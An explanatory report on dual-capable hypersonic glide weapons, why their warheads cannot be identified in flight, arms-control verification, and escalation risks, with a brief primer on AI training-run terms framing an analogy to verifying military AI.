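# Dual-capable hypersonic glide weapons and the verification of military AI

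## What are glide weapons, AI training runs and verification?

A hypersonic glide vehicle is an unpowered, manoeuvring craft that rides up on a rocket, separates from it, and flies through the atmosphere at Mach 5 (five times the speed of sound) or more. The vehicle and its rocket together form a glide weapon. Russia, China and the United States now have glide weapons in service. Such a weapon can carry a nuclear or a conventional (non-nuclear) warhead, and no known sensor can distinguish the two during flight.

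An AI training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. A government that wanted a treaty on military AI would face a difficulty similar to the one missiles pose, because the dangerous form of the technology looks like the permitted form. A building full of computer chips training a model to read hospital scans looks much like one training a model to pick out targets. Governments have argued for years about whether a state can accept limits on missiles when the two forms look alike, but they have barely started to discuss the same question for AI training.

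### How a glide weapon flies

The first minutes of a glide weapon's flight resemble those of any long-range missile. A booster climbs, drops its stages as they burn out, and releases its payload. *Attempted test launch, probably of Avangard, from Dombarovskiy* (Podvig, 2026) reconstructs this sequence for Russia's Avangard glider from the areas that Russian authorities closed for a planned test in September 2026. The missile was to leave a silo at Dombarovskiy, near the border with Kazakhstan, and head for the Kura test range in Kamchatka, on the Pacific. Its first stage would apparently have fallen near the town of Vikulovo in western Siberia. The second would have released the glider and then come down about 1,300 to 1,400 kilometres from the silo.

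From there, a ballistic missile's warhead coasts through space until it is nearly over its target. A glider instead re-enters the atmosphere almost immediately, pitches up and begins a long glide, as Aviation Week explained in *Does The U.S. Need A Nuclear-Armed Hypersonic Glide Vehicle?* Its shape gives it lift, as a wing does, and it can bank to turn some of that lift sideways and change course. It loses speed and height as it glides, then dives when it nears the target.

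The word "hypersonic" is misleading. Every warhead on a medium- or longer-range rocket travels at Mach 5 or more, roughly a mile a second, and a glider is no faster than a ballistic warhead, as the Congressional Research Service points out in its *Defense Primer* (2026). A glider's landing point is harder to predict. Once the rocket stops firing, gravity alone determines the path of an ordinary ballistic warhead until it re-enters the atmosphere, so a radar operator who tracks it briefly can calculate roughly where it will land. The same measurements of a glider show only the large area it could still reach. Uncertainty about where a weapon in flight will land is called target ambiguity.

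Low flight adds to the trouble. A ballistic warhead rises high above the horizon, where distant ground radars can pick it up. They detect a glider only late in its flight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025). Satellites would still register the heat of the launch, so a defender may learn early that a missile is on its way and late where it is going. (The two families do overlap a little. Some ballistic warheads can manoeuvre too, and some analysts suspect that Avangard is closer to one of those than to a true glider.)

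*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes a Chinese test in February 2023 in which US intelligence assessed that a glider covered about 2,100 kilometres in about 12 minutes, an average of nearly 3 kilometres a second. At that speed, a kilogram of anything carries about as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, so a conventional glider can destroy some targets by impact alone, provided it hits them. A half-tonne glider would arrive with the energy of at most about half a tonne of TNT. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) estimates the yield of the warhead on China's DF-26 missile at 425 kilotons, which is about 850,000 times as much. A nuclear glider can therefore miss by a wide margin and still destroy its target. The Congressional Research Service expects US gliders to be harder to build because they are conventional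 and so must be more accurate.

### What "dual-capable" can mean

A dual-capable weapon can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. But writers use the term for at least three situations, and an arms-control negotiator would have to treat each differently. China's missiles include examples of each.

Some analysts have described the DF-26 as a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. It is a road-mobile ballistic missile, without a glider, and has a range of about 4,000 kilometres. These analysts say crews can swap its warheads quickly, perhaps even after loading the missile onto its launch vehicle. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists doubts that it is so simple, because the nuclear mission needs special hardware, software and personnel. If the analysts are right, an inspection could not establish which warhead a DF-26 would carry the next day.

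Two missiles may also look alike but carry different warheads, and this may be true of the DF-26. The Pentagon lists three variants. In September 2025 China paraded a conventional version labeled DF-26D. If the letters follow the pattern of an older missile, the DF-26A would be nuclear, the DF-26C conventional, and the DF-26D a conventional anti-ship missile. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists assumes that about a third of China's roughly 300 DF-26 launchers have a nuclear mission, with about 100 warheads among them. If the variants are separate missiles, each has a fixed role, and outsiders have to tell them apart.

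Outsiders do not know the role of some other missiles. The DF-27 has a reported range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres and can probably carry a glider. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls it dual-capable, but notes that China's longer-range missiles already cover those distances for nuclear strikes, so the DF-27 could end up conventional. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military listed it among the conventional missiles, for use against land targets and ships. China may have decided the missile's role long ago. A statement that other governments believed would remove this kind of doubt, but it would not help with a missile that has interchangeable warheads.

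All of these involve warhead ambiguity, which is an observer's uncertainty, before or after launch, about whether a weapon is nuclear or conventional. Even a missile that can carry only one kind of warhead causes this ambiguity if the observer does not know about this limit or does not believe it.

### Who fields what in late 2026

Nobody seriously disputes that Russia's Avangard is nuclear. Twelve are in silos at Dombarovskiy, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), the website that Podvig runs. Each sits on an old SS-19 missile that could carry six ordinary warheads instead. The twelve make up about 1% of the roughly 1,090 warheads that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts on Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles in *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). President Putin presented the programme in 2018 as an answer to the US withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty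 that had limited missile defences. Russia declared the first Avangards operational in December 2019, a year after the most recent known flight test. It prepared another launch for September 2026, but Podvig concludes from what he calls circumstantial evidence that the launch did not take place. Moscow announced no success, and it let the airspace warnings run out, whereas it would probably have cancelled them after a failure.

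The US Army's Dark Eagle is a conventional weapon. In March 2026 Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the Army's missile programmes, said that the first battery was within weeks of having all its equipment. Bloomberg Government's *Army 'Very Close' to Fully Fielding First US Hypersonic Missile* (2026) contrasts this forecast with Pentagon assessments calling for more tests. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) still described the fielding as something to come in July. By 30 November Lozano was calling the battery "fully fielded", according to Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*. The Army had originally planned to field it in 2023, but failed tests in 2021 and 2022 and production problems caused much of the delay. A battery has four launchers with up to eight missiles,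 and the range is 1,725 miles (about 2,800 kilometres). The Navy plans to fire the same glider from ships and submarines. The authority to use Dark Eagle lies with US Strategic Command, which also commands US nuclear forces, and this might interest a foreign government.

Sources disagree about whether China's DF-17 is dual-capable. It is a medium-range missile with a glider on top and a range of perhaps 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres. Chinese official media first showed a launch in June 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese official media showcases DF-17 hypersonic missile launch for first time* (2026). In 2022 the Pentagon wrote that the DF-17 was primarily conventional but might carry nuclear warheads. Its later annual reports described the missile only as conventional. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists therefore regards the claim that the DF-17 is dual-capable as unsubstantiated, and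 leaves the missile out of its count of Chinese nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service, however, wrote in August 2025 that the gliders of both Russia and China were "potentially armed with nuclear warheads". In its May 2026 primer, it still wrote that the United States, unlike Russia and China, was not known to be developing nuclear gliders.

These accounts can be partly reconciled, because the Congressional Research Service was describing China's programmes as a whole. The Pentagon judged in 2024 that China was probably developing a strategic glider, meaning a long-range one for nuclear use. In July 2021 China tested a system that carried a glider around the world, covering some 40,000 kilometres in more than 100 minutes. The DF-17 itself could still be conventional. On present evidence "conventional" is the better description of it, though that judgement relies heavily on Pentagon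 wording that has already changed once.

Other countries are further behind. In 2021, France was preparing to flight-test a glider called V-MaX, but its officials had not declared an operational role for it. South Korea has now successfully tested its own glider for the first time, as Trevithick (2026) reported on 9 October in *First Look At Hypersonic Boost-Glide Vehicle Just Tested By South Korea*. Only days before that test, North Korea launched what it claimed was a hypersonic missile (CNA, *What are hypersonic weapons, who has them and why do they matter*, 2026).

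Americans have also debated whether to build a nuclear glider. Aviation Week reported in 2021 that Pentagon policy ruled out nuclear and dual-use versions of the conventional gliders. In August 2020 the Air Force published a request for ideas that included heat protection for a glider of intercontinental range. It withdrew the request after a reporter asked about it, and defence officials restated their commitment to a non-nuclear role. Three months later General Timothy Ray, head of the command that runs the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, raised the possibility of a nuclear glider in case policymakers gave up one leg of the nuclear triad (land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers).

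The case against nuclear-armed US gliders is that neither Russia nor China can stop a massive US missile attack, so a weapon designed to evade defences adds nothing. Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, went further. She argued that Russia's Avangard glider is stabilising because it eases Russian fears about American missile defences, and that Washington should do nothing in return. Thomas Mahnken, who headed a defence think tank, also wanted only conventional gliders for the time being, but would not rule out nuclear ones permanently. The disagreement depends on whether Russian and Chinese defences stay weak, because the main argument for the present conventional-only policy would no longer hold if either country built a defence that could blunt a large attack.

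That policy was apparently still in place in 2026, but the United States could reverse it without changing anything that a foreign satellite could photograph. For now, other governments have to take its word for what Dark Eagle carries. On the published evidence, no glider in service takes interchangeable warheads, so the ambiguity comes from the limits on what outsiders can check.

### Verification

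Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are complying. States generally want to catch significant breaches early enough to respond, so verification does not have to catch every breach.

The simplest tool is the declaration. A state tells the others what it has, where it keeps it and sometimes when it will test it. The declaration may be false, but the others can check it, and a single undeclared missile is then evidence of cheating. Even notices issued for another purpose can reveal a lot. Russia issued its September warnings to keep aircraft and villagers out of danger. Podvig noticed that the closed area at Dombarovskiy covered the silo used in earlier Avangard tests but not the one from which Russia launches Sarmat, its new heavy missile. He also noticed that the authorities had warned people away from the Vikulovo area before Avangard tests in 2013, 2015, 2016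 and 2018. From this he could identify Avangard as the probable weapon, though such a notice would not reveal its warhead.

National technical means are a state's own satellites and other sensors, which it uses without the inspected party's help. They work best on large, stationary objects. Private analysts now do similar work with commercial satellite images, and have found it easier to count China's new missile silos than to learn what is in them. They have found 320 of these silos in three fields in China's northern deserts. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that a thorough search of images from several companies found no widespread loading, but adds that it may still have happened.

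In an on-site inspection, inspectors visit a site to look and measure under rules the parties agreed beforehand. They can answer questions that satellites cannot, but states resist inspections because a visitor who comes to check one thing may learn several others. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, provided for all of these methods. It lapsed in February 2026, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

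### The vocabulary of AI computing

An AI model is, for these purposes, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input into an output, such as a question into an answer or a photograph into a list of the objects in it. In a training run, computers set the weights by feeding the model examples, such as passages of text with the next word hidden. They measure how far each prediction is from the right answer, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the process an enormous number of times. The largest runs occupy many thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for weeks or months.

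Compute is the amount of calculation used, and engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single sum or multiplication. The total is the number of chips times their speed times the duration. Suppose that 10,000 chips each sustain 10^15 operations a second for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Then

10^4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 = 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Half as many chips running for twice as long would give the same compute figure. So would the same run on completely different data, because compute measures only the amount of calculation.

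Fine-tuning is further, much smaller training that adapts a trained model to a task. The developer starts from the model's weights and continues training on a narrower set of examples, such as legal contracts or aerial photographs with the vehicles marked. This may take a few chips for a few hours or days, whereas the original run took thousands of chips for months. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do it, not just the original developer.

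Deployment means putting a trained model to use, and each use is an inference. During inference the weights don't change; the computer only runs an input through them. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, though a service with many millions of users may eventually use more compute for inference than it used for the training run. Because the weights are a file that can be copied, people can deploy a model far from the data centre that produced it, such as on a rented server, on a laptop if the model is small enough, or on a military network with no outside connection.

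## Why can a glide vehicle's warhead not be identified in flight?

Other governments have to take Washington's word for what Dark Eagle carries, and a launch would give them no way to check it. Lieutenant General Lozano has said that the missile can reach mainland China from the US island of Guam, according to TWZ's *New Dark Eagle Hypersonic Weapon Details Emerge*. If the US Army fired one from there, analysts in Beijing, Moscow and Pyongyang would want to know within minutes what was on board.

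### What the satellites and radars register

The booster is easier to identify than the warhead. Its exhaust is hot enough for infrared sensors on satellites to detect, and during the Gulf War of 1990–91 American early-warning satellites routinely detected launches of Iraq's short-range Scud missiles. A state with such satellites would learn when and where the Dark Eagle was launched and roughly which way it was heading. Analysts could make a fair guess at the type of rocket from how bright the exhaust plume was and how long it lasted. The booster then burns out and the glider separates from it.

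The glider still gives off heat, because the air it flies through heats its skin. *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) calculated how brightly a one-tonne glider would glow at 6 kilometres a second, and concluded that American satellites could follow it for most of its flight. *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission* (Candler and Leyva, 2022) simulated the airflow in more detail and found the glider about fifteen times dimmer. Tracy and Wright had in effect tilted the craft's nose up by only 5.5 degrees, too little to keep it in level flight. At about 14 degrees, where it glides best, the upper side that a satellite looks down on faces away from the oncoming air and stays cooler. Tracy and Wright's heating formula also gave temperatures that were too high.

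The table compares the two results with the faintest source that each generation of American satellite can probably detect. Values are in kilowatts per steradian, a measure of the power a source emits in a given direction.

| Satellites | Faintest detectable source | Glider, Tracy and Wright | Glider, Candler and Leyva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Support Program (from the 1970s) | 20 | 43 | 3 |
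| Space-Based Infrared System (from 2011) | 6 | 370 | 22 |

The correction looks sound, and on the corrected figures only the newer American satellites could follow the glider. But Dark Eagle is an American weapon, so a country such as Russia or China would be trying to identify it. Russia has had infrared warning satellites since the 1970s, and China was reportedly building its own with Russian help when Tracy and Wright wrote. If their sensors are closer to the older American ones, they would detect only "the launch of a weapon that would quickly disappear from view", as Acton (2015), in *Prompt Global Strike*, told a congressional subcommittee. (James Acton is a physicist who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.) Dark Eagle would also be fainter than the modelled craft because it flies more slowly.

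Surface radar detects a glider only near the end of its flight, because the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying object until it comes close. A radar at sea level can detect a glider at height h from at most about √(2Rh) away, where R is the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres. For a height of 40 kilometres, that is roughly 700 kilometres, which a glider moving at 2 kilometres a second covers in six minutes. This matches a RAND Corporation calculation quoted in the American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons Primer* (2019). For a weapon with a range of 3,000 kilometres, RAND found that a surface radar would detect a glider about 6 minutes before impact, compared with about 12 minutes for a ballistic warhead.

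The radar echo gives the glider's position and speed, and some idea of its size and shape. Radio waves bounce off the outside of the craft, so they carry no information about what is inside. Missile defenders can work without that information. They need to know how many missiles are coming, where they are and where they are going, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles’ Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable*. Engineers design the sensors to supply that.

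### Mass, shape and path

A payload could still show indirectly if it changed the glider's weight, outline or route. Weight does have an effect. A glider in level flight settles at the height where the air is dense enough for its lift to hold it up. Rearranged slightly, the condition that Candler and Leyva use is

ρ = (2m / C_L A) × (g/V² − 1/R)

Here ρ is the density of the air, m the glider's mass, V its speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and R the glider's distance from the centre of the Earth. C_L A measures how much lift the glider's shape and tilt produce. Density rises in proportion to mass, so a heavier glider has to fly lower, in thicker air.

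TWZ reported an Army officer's statement that Dark Eagle's warhead weighs less than 30 pounds (14 kilograms) and serves only to scatter projectiles. A nuclear warhead might weigh a hundred kilograms more. That would add a tenth to the mass of a one-tonne glider, which would then need air a tenth denser to hold it up and would fly about 0.8 kilometres lower. A good enough satellite system might detect this difference, since Tracy and Wright cite an estimate that one like the newer American system could fix a glider's position to within 300 metres. But tilting the nose by a degree or so would change the glider's height about as much as the extra weight would. To infer the warhead from the height, an analyst would have to know the craft's aerodynamics almost as well as its designers do.

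Knowing a glider's exact weight would reveal little about whether its warhead is nuclear. Tracy (2020), in *Is the United States Planning a Nuclear-Armed, Intercontinental-Range, Hypersonic Missile?*, pointed out that American test gliders have carried up to 450 kilograms of tungsten ballast, more than many modern US nuclear warheads weigh. To hide a change of payload, engineers could replace some of the ballast with a nuclear warhead while keeping the total weight, balance and outer shell the same, and the glider would fly the same path. Tracy concluded that the line between conventional gliders and nuclear missiles "is one of policy, not technology". That may be too sweeping for a glider as small as Dark Eagle's, which might not have room for a nuclear warhead without a redesign, but foreign analysts can rely only on the Army's description of its interior.

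### Counting neutrons

Radiation escapes through the skin of a nuclear weapon, and inspectors can detect it at close range. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) report in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* that they used a portable detector to find signs of uranium and plutonium through a missile's launch tube on a Soviet cruiser. They judged that the detector would probably have worked 4 metres from the warhead.

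A warhead in flight is hard to identify because it is far from any detector. In *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, a joint American and Soviet study, Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990) calculated how many neutrons a simple warhead with 4 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium would emit. About 6% of that plutonium is plutonium-240, an isotope whose atoms often split without any outside trigger and release neutrons. Each kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium produces about 56,000 neutrons a second, so 4 kilograms produce 224,000. Some of these neutrons split other atoms on their way out, which multiplies the number by about 1.9, to about 420,000. The study rounds this to 400,000 neutrons a second at the warhead's surface.

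These neutrons spread out in all directions. At 100 kilometres they are passing through a sphere with an area of 4π × (100,000 m)², or 1.26 × 10^11 square metres. The number reaching each square metre is then

400,000 ÷ (1.26 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 × 10^-6 neutrons a second.

That is one neutron every 3.6 days. In that time, natural background radiation would send about 16 million neutrons through the same square metre at sea level, at the study's rate of 50 a second. The calculation also leaves out the air, which would stop nearly all the warhead's neutrons before they reached the ground. A satellite above the atmosphere would avoid that problem, but the early-warning satellites that stay over one point on the Equator are about 36,000 kilometres up. At that distance, one of the warhead's neutrons would pass through a given square metre about every 1,300 years.

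Even a detector close to the flight path would usually miss the warhead, because the glider passes too quickly. Fetter and colleagues calculated that a warhead's neutrons equal the background at 25 metres, and that a detector of about 100 kilograms would need about a minute to find a plutonium warhead at 40 metres. Suppose a glider passes such a detector at a distance of 25 metres and a speed of 2 kilometres a second. Over the whole pass, 2 neutrons per square metre would reach the detector from the warhead. The detector has an area of 0.3 square metres and counts 14% of the neutrons that hit it, so it would count 0.08 neutrons on average. In about eleven passes out of twelve, it would count none.

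Detecting no neutrons would not prove that a warhead was non-nuclear. In the same study, a warhead with a uranium core and a tungsten casing emitted only 30 neutrons a second, too few to stand out from the background even at its surface. The team doubted that either country had a warhead so hard to detect, but accepted that designers could probably make one. Gamma rays, the other radiation that escapes, would not help either, because they fell to the background level within 20 metres.

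### Half an hour at most

The Army's older figure for Dark Eagle's range is 1,725 miles. A hypersonic weapon travels at Mach 5 or faster, and Mach 5 is about a mile a second, so the flight would last at most about 29 minutes. In December 2025 officers gave newer figures of 2,175 miles in under 20 minutes. That is an average of at least 1.8 miles a second, at which the older range would take less than 16 minutes. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* gives similar times of 15 to 30 minutes for strikes from thousands of kilometres away.

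An observer without good satellites would have no track of the glider for most of those 29 minutes. Even if a one-square-metre detector could stay within 100 kilometres of the glider the whole time, it would have about one chance in 180 of being hit by a single neutron from the warhead.

### What observers infer instead

Analysts would therefore have to judge the warhead from what they already believed about the missile. Acton (2020) argues in *Is It a Nuke?* that a state that has misjudged a weapon before launch will probably keep misjudging it afterwards.

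Satellites can register the type of booster, but this is not reliable evidence of the warhead because engineers often put gliders on rockets they already have. Tracy notes that American tests used the Minotaur IV, a rebuilt version of the Peacekeeper missile, which once carried nuclear warheads. A foreign analyst who compared its plume with old records would have matched it to a nuclear missile. Dark Eagle has its own booster, which makes it easier to identify, although the Navy plans to use the same booster on submarines. Analysts can also get the type of rocket wrong. In 1995 Russia briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a nuclear-armed Trident missile from an American submarine. How seriously Russian leaders took the warning is still disputed.

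The Pentagon used to argue that an American glider's flight path would mark it as conventional, because nuclear missiles followed ballistic paths. According to Acton, the Pentagon concentrated its long-range conventional programme on gliders largely for this reason. He was not persuaded, because an observer who loses the glider after launch cannot see its path. Satellites that can follow a glider weaken this objection. But Russia has had a nuclear glider in service since 2019, so a gliding path is no longer a sign of a conventional weapon. An American glider's path would reassure only an observer who already believed that the United States had no nuclear gliders.

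A launch site is an unreliable guide to a glide vehicle's warhead because nuclear and conventional forces can share it. Acton (2018) notes that some American and Russian ports host submarines both with and without nuclear weapons, and that some Chinese missile bases are responsible for both nuclear and conventional brigades. China seems to keep the brigades themselves apart, but mobile launchers leave their garrisons in a crisis, and nuclear and conventional versions of the same missile may disperse to overlapping areas. Russia appears to separate few of its missiles by role.

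One missile or a handful suggests a conventional strike, since a state starting a nuclear war would presumably fire many more. Some analysts find this reassuring, but others answer that more missiles could follow. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima is a precedent for a nuclear attack by a small force. In the weeks before it, American crews flew small, unescorted groups of B-29 bombers over Japan, partly so that the Japanese would get used to them, and the defenders presumably saw no special threat in the aircraft that carried the bomb. The number of missiles is even less informative for gliders, because no country has many. A Dark Eagle battery has at most eight missiles and Russia has twelve Avangards, so either force could send only a few.

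A glide vehicle's target may not reveal which warhead it carries. The US Army wants Dark Eagle for heavily defended targets that it must hit quickly, such as air defences and command posts, and a nuclear attacker would want to destroy many of the same targets. When Acton testified in 2015, China's nuclear missiles and conventional anti-ship missiles reportedly shared one command system, parts of which were deep underground. A glider heading for one of those underground sites could have been meant to protect American aircraft carriers or to cut Beijing off from its nuclear forces.

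Accuracy in tests is better evidence, but only poor accuracy helps identify the warhead. Acton explains in *Hypersonic Weapons Explainer* (2018) that only a conventional glider has to land within a few metres of its target. A glider that keeps missing by hundreds of metres is therefore almost certainly meant for nuclear use, but an accurate one could carry either kind of warhead. Acton thought that Russia might one day give Avangard a conventional warhead if it could make the glider accurate enough. In a real attack, the precise steering comes in the last moments, so the glider's accuracy can't be observed earlier in the flight.

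Published judgements of China's first glider show how uncertain this kind of reasoning is. The US Air Force's intelligence centre linked the glider to China's nuclear forces, and in 2015 Acton saw no particular reason to doubt that. In 2018 he still thought the glider would probably carry nuclear warheads at first, but he called the evidence far from conclusive. The Pentagon's recent reports describe the DF-17, the missile that carries the glider, only as conventional. China may have changed its plans, or the early assessments may have been wrong.

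According to Acton, leaders without firm evidence tend to assume that an ambiguous weapon is nuclear, partly out of military caution. American officials made errors in both directions during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The CIA judged that all the Soviet coastal-defence cruise missiles in Cuba were conventional, but the Soviet Union had also shipped nuclear warheads for them. American leaders assumed, on very little direct evidence, that two types of Soviet aircraft there had nuclear weapons.

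### What gliders add

Most of these difficulties apply equally to ballistic missiles. The warhead of a DF-26, China's road-mobile ballistic missile, is just as hidden inside its casing, and its neutrons spread out in the same way. Acton's example of a mistaken warhead in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* is a conventional DF-26 that American intelligence takes for the nuclear version. In 2006, before any country had a glider in service, the Bush administration proposed putting conventional warheads on some Trident missiles, and members of Congress worried that Russia might mistake one for a nuclear attack.

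Gliders add target ambiguity, or doubt about where the weapon will land. (Acton calls this "destination ambiguity" and uses "target ambiguity" for doubt about the purpose of a strike, as with the shared Chinese bunkers.) Pyongyang and Shanghai are both within 3,500 kilometres of Guam, and a glider can turn in flight. A Dark Eagle fired from Guam at North Korea might therefore leave Chinese commanders unsure for much of its flight whether it was headed for China.

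How long a glider's target stays uncertain depends on the observer's satellites. Tracy and Wright calculated that if a system like the newer American one tracked a glider until it became too faint, the glider could then travel at most another 400 kilometres forward and 200 to the side, leaving a possible target area about the size of Pennsylvania. If satellites lose track of it as soon as its booster burns out, the area is far larger until radar finds the glider again. Uncertainty about the target and uncertainty about the warhead also make each other worse, because the likely target is one of the few clues to the warhead, and the observer may not know the target until the last few minutes.

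### Does "not until impact" hold?

No satellite or radar now in use could tell a nuclear glider in flight from a conventional one of the same shape and weight. Judging by neutron calculations, there is also no prospect of a detector that could do so from a useful distance.

But an observer may know before launch whether a glider's warhead is nuclear or conventional. An analyst tracking an Avangard would not need a sensor to conclude that it was nuclear. If a glider has only one role, and others accept this, they only need to identify the type of missile in flight, and satellites have some chance of doing that.

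A claim that a weapon is conventional is harder to believe than a claim that it is nuclear, because few governments would expect to gain from falsely declaring a weapon nuclear. This is true even when the hardware supports the conventional claim. The American B-1B bomber lost its nuclear role in 1994, and engineers later altered it so that it could not carry nuclear weapons. When the United States flew B-1Bs near the Korean Peninsula in 2017 as a show of conventional strength, North Korea denounced one of the exercises as a "nuclear bomb dropping drill". Acton thinks North Korea probably misread the exercise, but cautions that its statements may not reflect what its leaders believed. The United States could also have let foreign inspectors examine the bomber on the ground.

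## How could mistaking one warhead for the other lead to escalation?

Mistaking a conventional weapon for a nuclear one is called a false positive. North Korea made this mistake in 2017 if it really believed that the B-1B was a nuclear bomber. The CIA made the opposite mistake, a false negative, in 1962 when it took nuclear cruise missiles in Cuba for conventional ones. Acton's *Is It a Nuke?* explains how either mistake could push a crisis towards a nuclear war that neither side had planned, which he calls inadvertent escalation.

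He considers a mistaken belief about the warhead more dangerous than doubt. Leaders who know that they cannot tell what a missile carries may be more careful. But he expects most leaders in a crisis to assume the warhead is nuclear and plan on that basis.

The consequences also depend on when the mistake happens:

| When | Conventional weapon taken for a nuclear one | Nuclear weapon taken for a conventional one |
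|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The observer believes its opponent is threatening or preparing a nuclear attack, and reacts to that | The observer misses a nuclear threat, or attacks weapons it would otherwise have left alone |
| After launch | The observer may fire nuclear weapons before the missile lands | The mistake matters little, because the explosion reveals it within minutes |

### Minutes to decide

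Until 2020, nearly all the debate was about a target state mistaking a conventional missile in flight for a nuclear one. Its leaders would have minutes to decide, and in practice they could either wait for the impact or order a nuclear reply. Acton points out that only the United States and Russia have the equipment and procedures to order that reply before the incoming warhead detonates. Leaders in India, Pakistan or North Korea would have to wait for the explosion whatever they believed, and would then know whether the warhead was nuclear. He suspects that a mistake in flight could set off a nuclear exchange only in a war between the United States and Russia, though he added in 2020 that China might be moving towards the same capability. If China now has it, mistaking a Dark Eagle fired from Guam for a nuclear missile could also set off a nuclear exchange.

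Optimists argue that Russia would have no rational reason to respond immediately to a small attack, because a few missiles cannot destroy its retaliatory forces and its leaders lose little by waiting to see whether the warheads are nuclear. Pessimists reply that a small attack might be the start of a large one, and that even a slight chance of a nuclear response is too great a risk. Acton describes the argument as rancorous and stuck. He thinks a nuclear response would probably be unlikely, partly because it is so hard to launch one in the time available.

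The optimists seem to be right about a strike on, say, an airfield. But their argument assumes that waiting is safe, so it is much weaker if the incoming missiles could kill the people who would order retaliation.

### The request to send Dark Eagle to the Middle East

That problem came up at the end of April 2026, when US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, asked for Dark Eagle during a ceasefire in the war with Iran. Iran had moved its launchers out of range of the Army's Precision Strike Missile, which can hit targets more than 300 miles away, according to the Miami Herald's *US seeks to deploy hypersonic missile for the first time against Iran*.

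The military case was weak. The first batch of Dark Eagles had eight missiles, and the Army did not yet have them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Dark Eagle in the Desert* (2026) compares those eight with more than 200 Iranian launchers that were probably still usable and, by Israeli estimates, about 1,000 medium-range missiles.

The effect on Russia might have been larger. With a range of 2,175 miles (3,500 kilometres), the newer figure, Dark Eagle could reach Moscow from Jordan, as well as the bases of some of Russia's mobile intercontinental missiles. Russia's early-warning radars cover the south less well than the pole or Europe. Only the radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, is well placed to detect a launch from Jordan, and a Ukrainian attack damaged that site in 2024. The Foreign Policy Research Institute concluded that Russian leaders who feared a sudden strike on themselves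 might "go bigger earlier" in a war. It also thought Russia had partly got used to the threat, because the US Army had earlier planned to base Dark Eagle in Germany.

A conventional missile that can kill a country's leaders is frightening enough to cause escalation even if nobody mistakes its warhead. Doubt about the warhead would make things worse, and so would doubt about the target, which would depend on where the launchers stood. From Jordan, Iran lies to the east and Moscow almost due north, so Russian officers would learn a good deal about a rocket's target from even a brief look at it. A missile fired from central Saudi Arabia at Tabriz, in north-western Iran, would set off within about ten degrees of the direction of Moscow, which is roughly at the limit of the missile's range.

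The outcome of the request is unclear. Around the start of May, officials had not confirmed it and no deployment had been announced, according to Fox News' *US considers first-ever Dark Eagle deployment as Iran pushes beyond strike range*. When the Army declared its first battery ready at the end of November, Forces News reported plans for a second and third battery but did not mention the Middle East.

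### Weeks to get it wrong

Acton thinks that the period before launch is probably the more dangerous one, and he gives three reasons.

A government has only minutes to react to a missile in flight, but it can watch a mobile launcher or a bomber for hours, days or even weeks. In that time, a worried government can take many steps short of nuclear war, such as moving its own nuclear missiles out of their bases, issuing threats or bombing the launchers that alarm it. Leaders are more likely to take these steps than to launch nuclear weapons because the steps are less drastic.

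False negatives, in which a state mistakes a nuclear missile for a conventional one, matter more before launch than in flight. Once the missile is in flight, the state will suffer a nuclear explosion whether or not it identifies the warhead correctly, so the mistake adds little to the danger. Before launch, the mistake can lead the state to do something it would never have done if it had known the missile was nuclear.

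He also points out that many more countries are at risk. Any nuclear-armed state can watch its neighbours' launchers and aircraft, even with fairly basic equipment. North Korea's air-defence radars can detect American bombers near its borders, particularly when the United States wants the bombers to be seen.

One weakness in the argument about time is that a government with weeks to make a mistake also has weeks to correct it. In 1978 American surveillance flights could not establish which version of the Soviet MiG-23 had arrived in Cuba. One version was purely conventional, while the other had a nuclear role and differed mainly in parts that aerial cameras could not see. The question reached the defence secretary and the national security adviser, and the secretary of state complained to the Soviet ambassador. In February 1979 Cuba's armed forces magazine printed good photographs of the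 aircraft, probably on Soviet instructions, and the CIA could see that they were the conventional version. Settling the question took about three months in peacetime. Acton doubts that governments in a crisis would have that long, or that the other side would always be so helpful.

### From a mistake to escalation

Mistaking one warhead for the other can mislead a government about what its opponent intends. Suppose a state sends nuclear-armed bombers forward as a warning, but its opponent assumes they are conventionally armed and carries on as before. The first state concludes that its warning was ignored, and may escalate. Governments have missed nuclear warnings even without confusion over warheads. During the Berlin crisis of 1958–59, the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in East Germany to back up its threats, and President Eisenhower probably never knew they were there.

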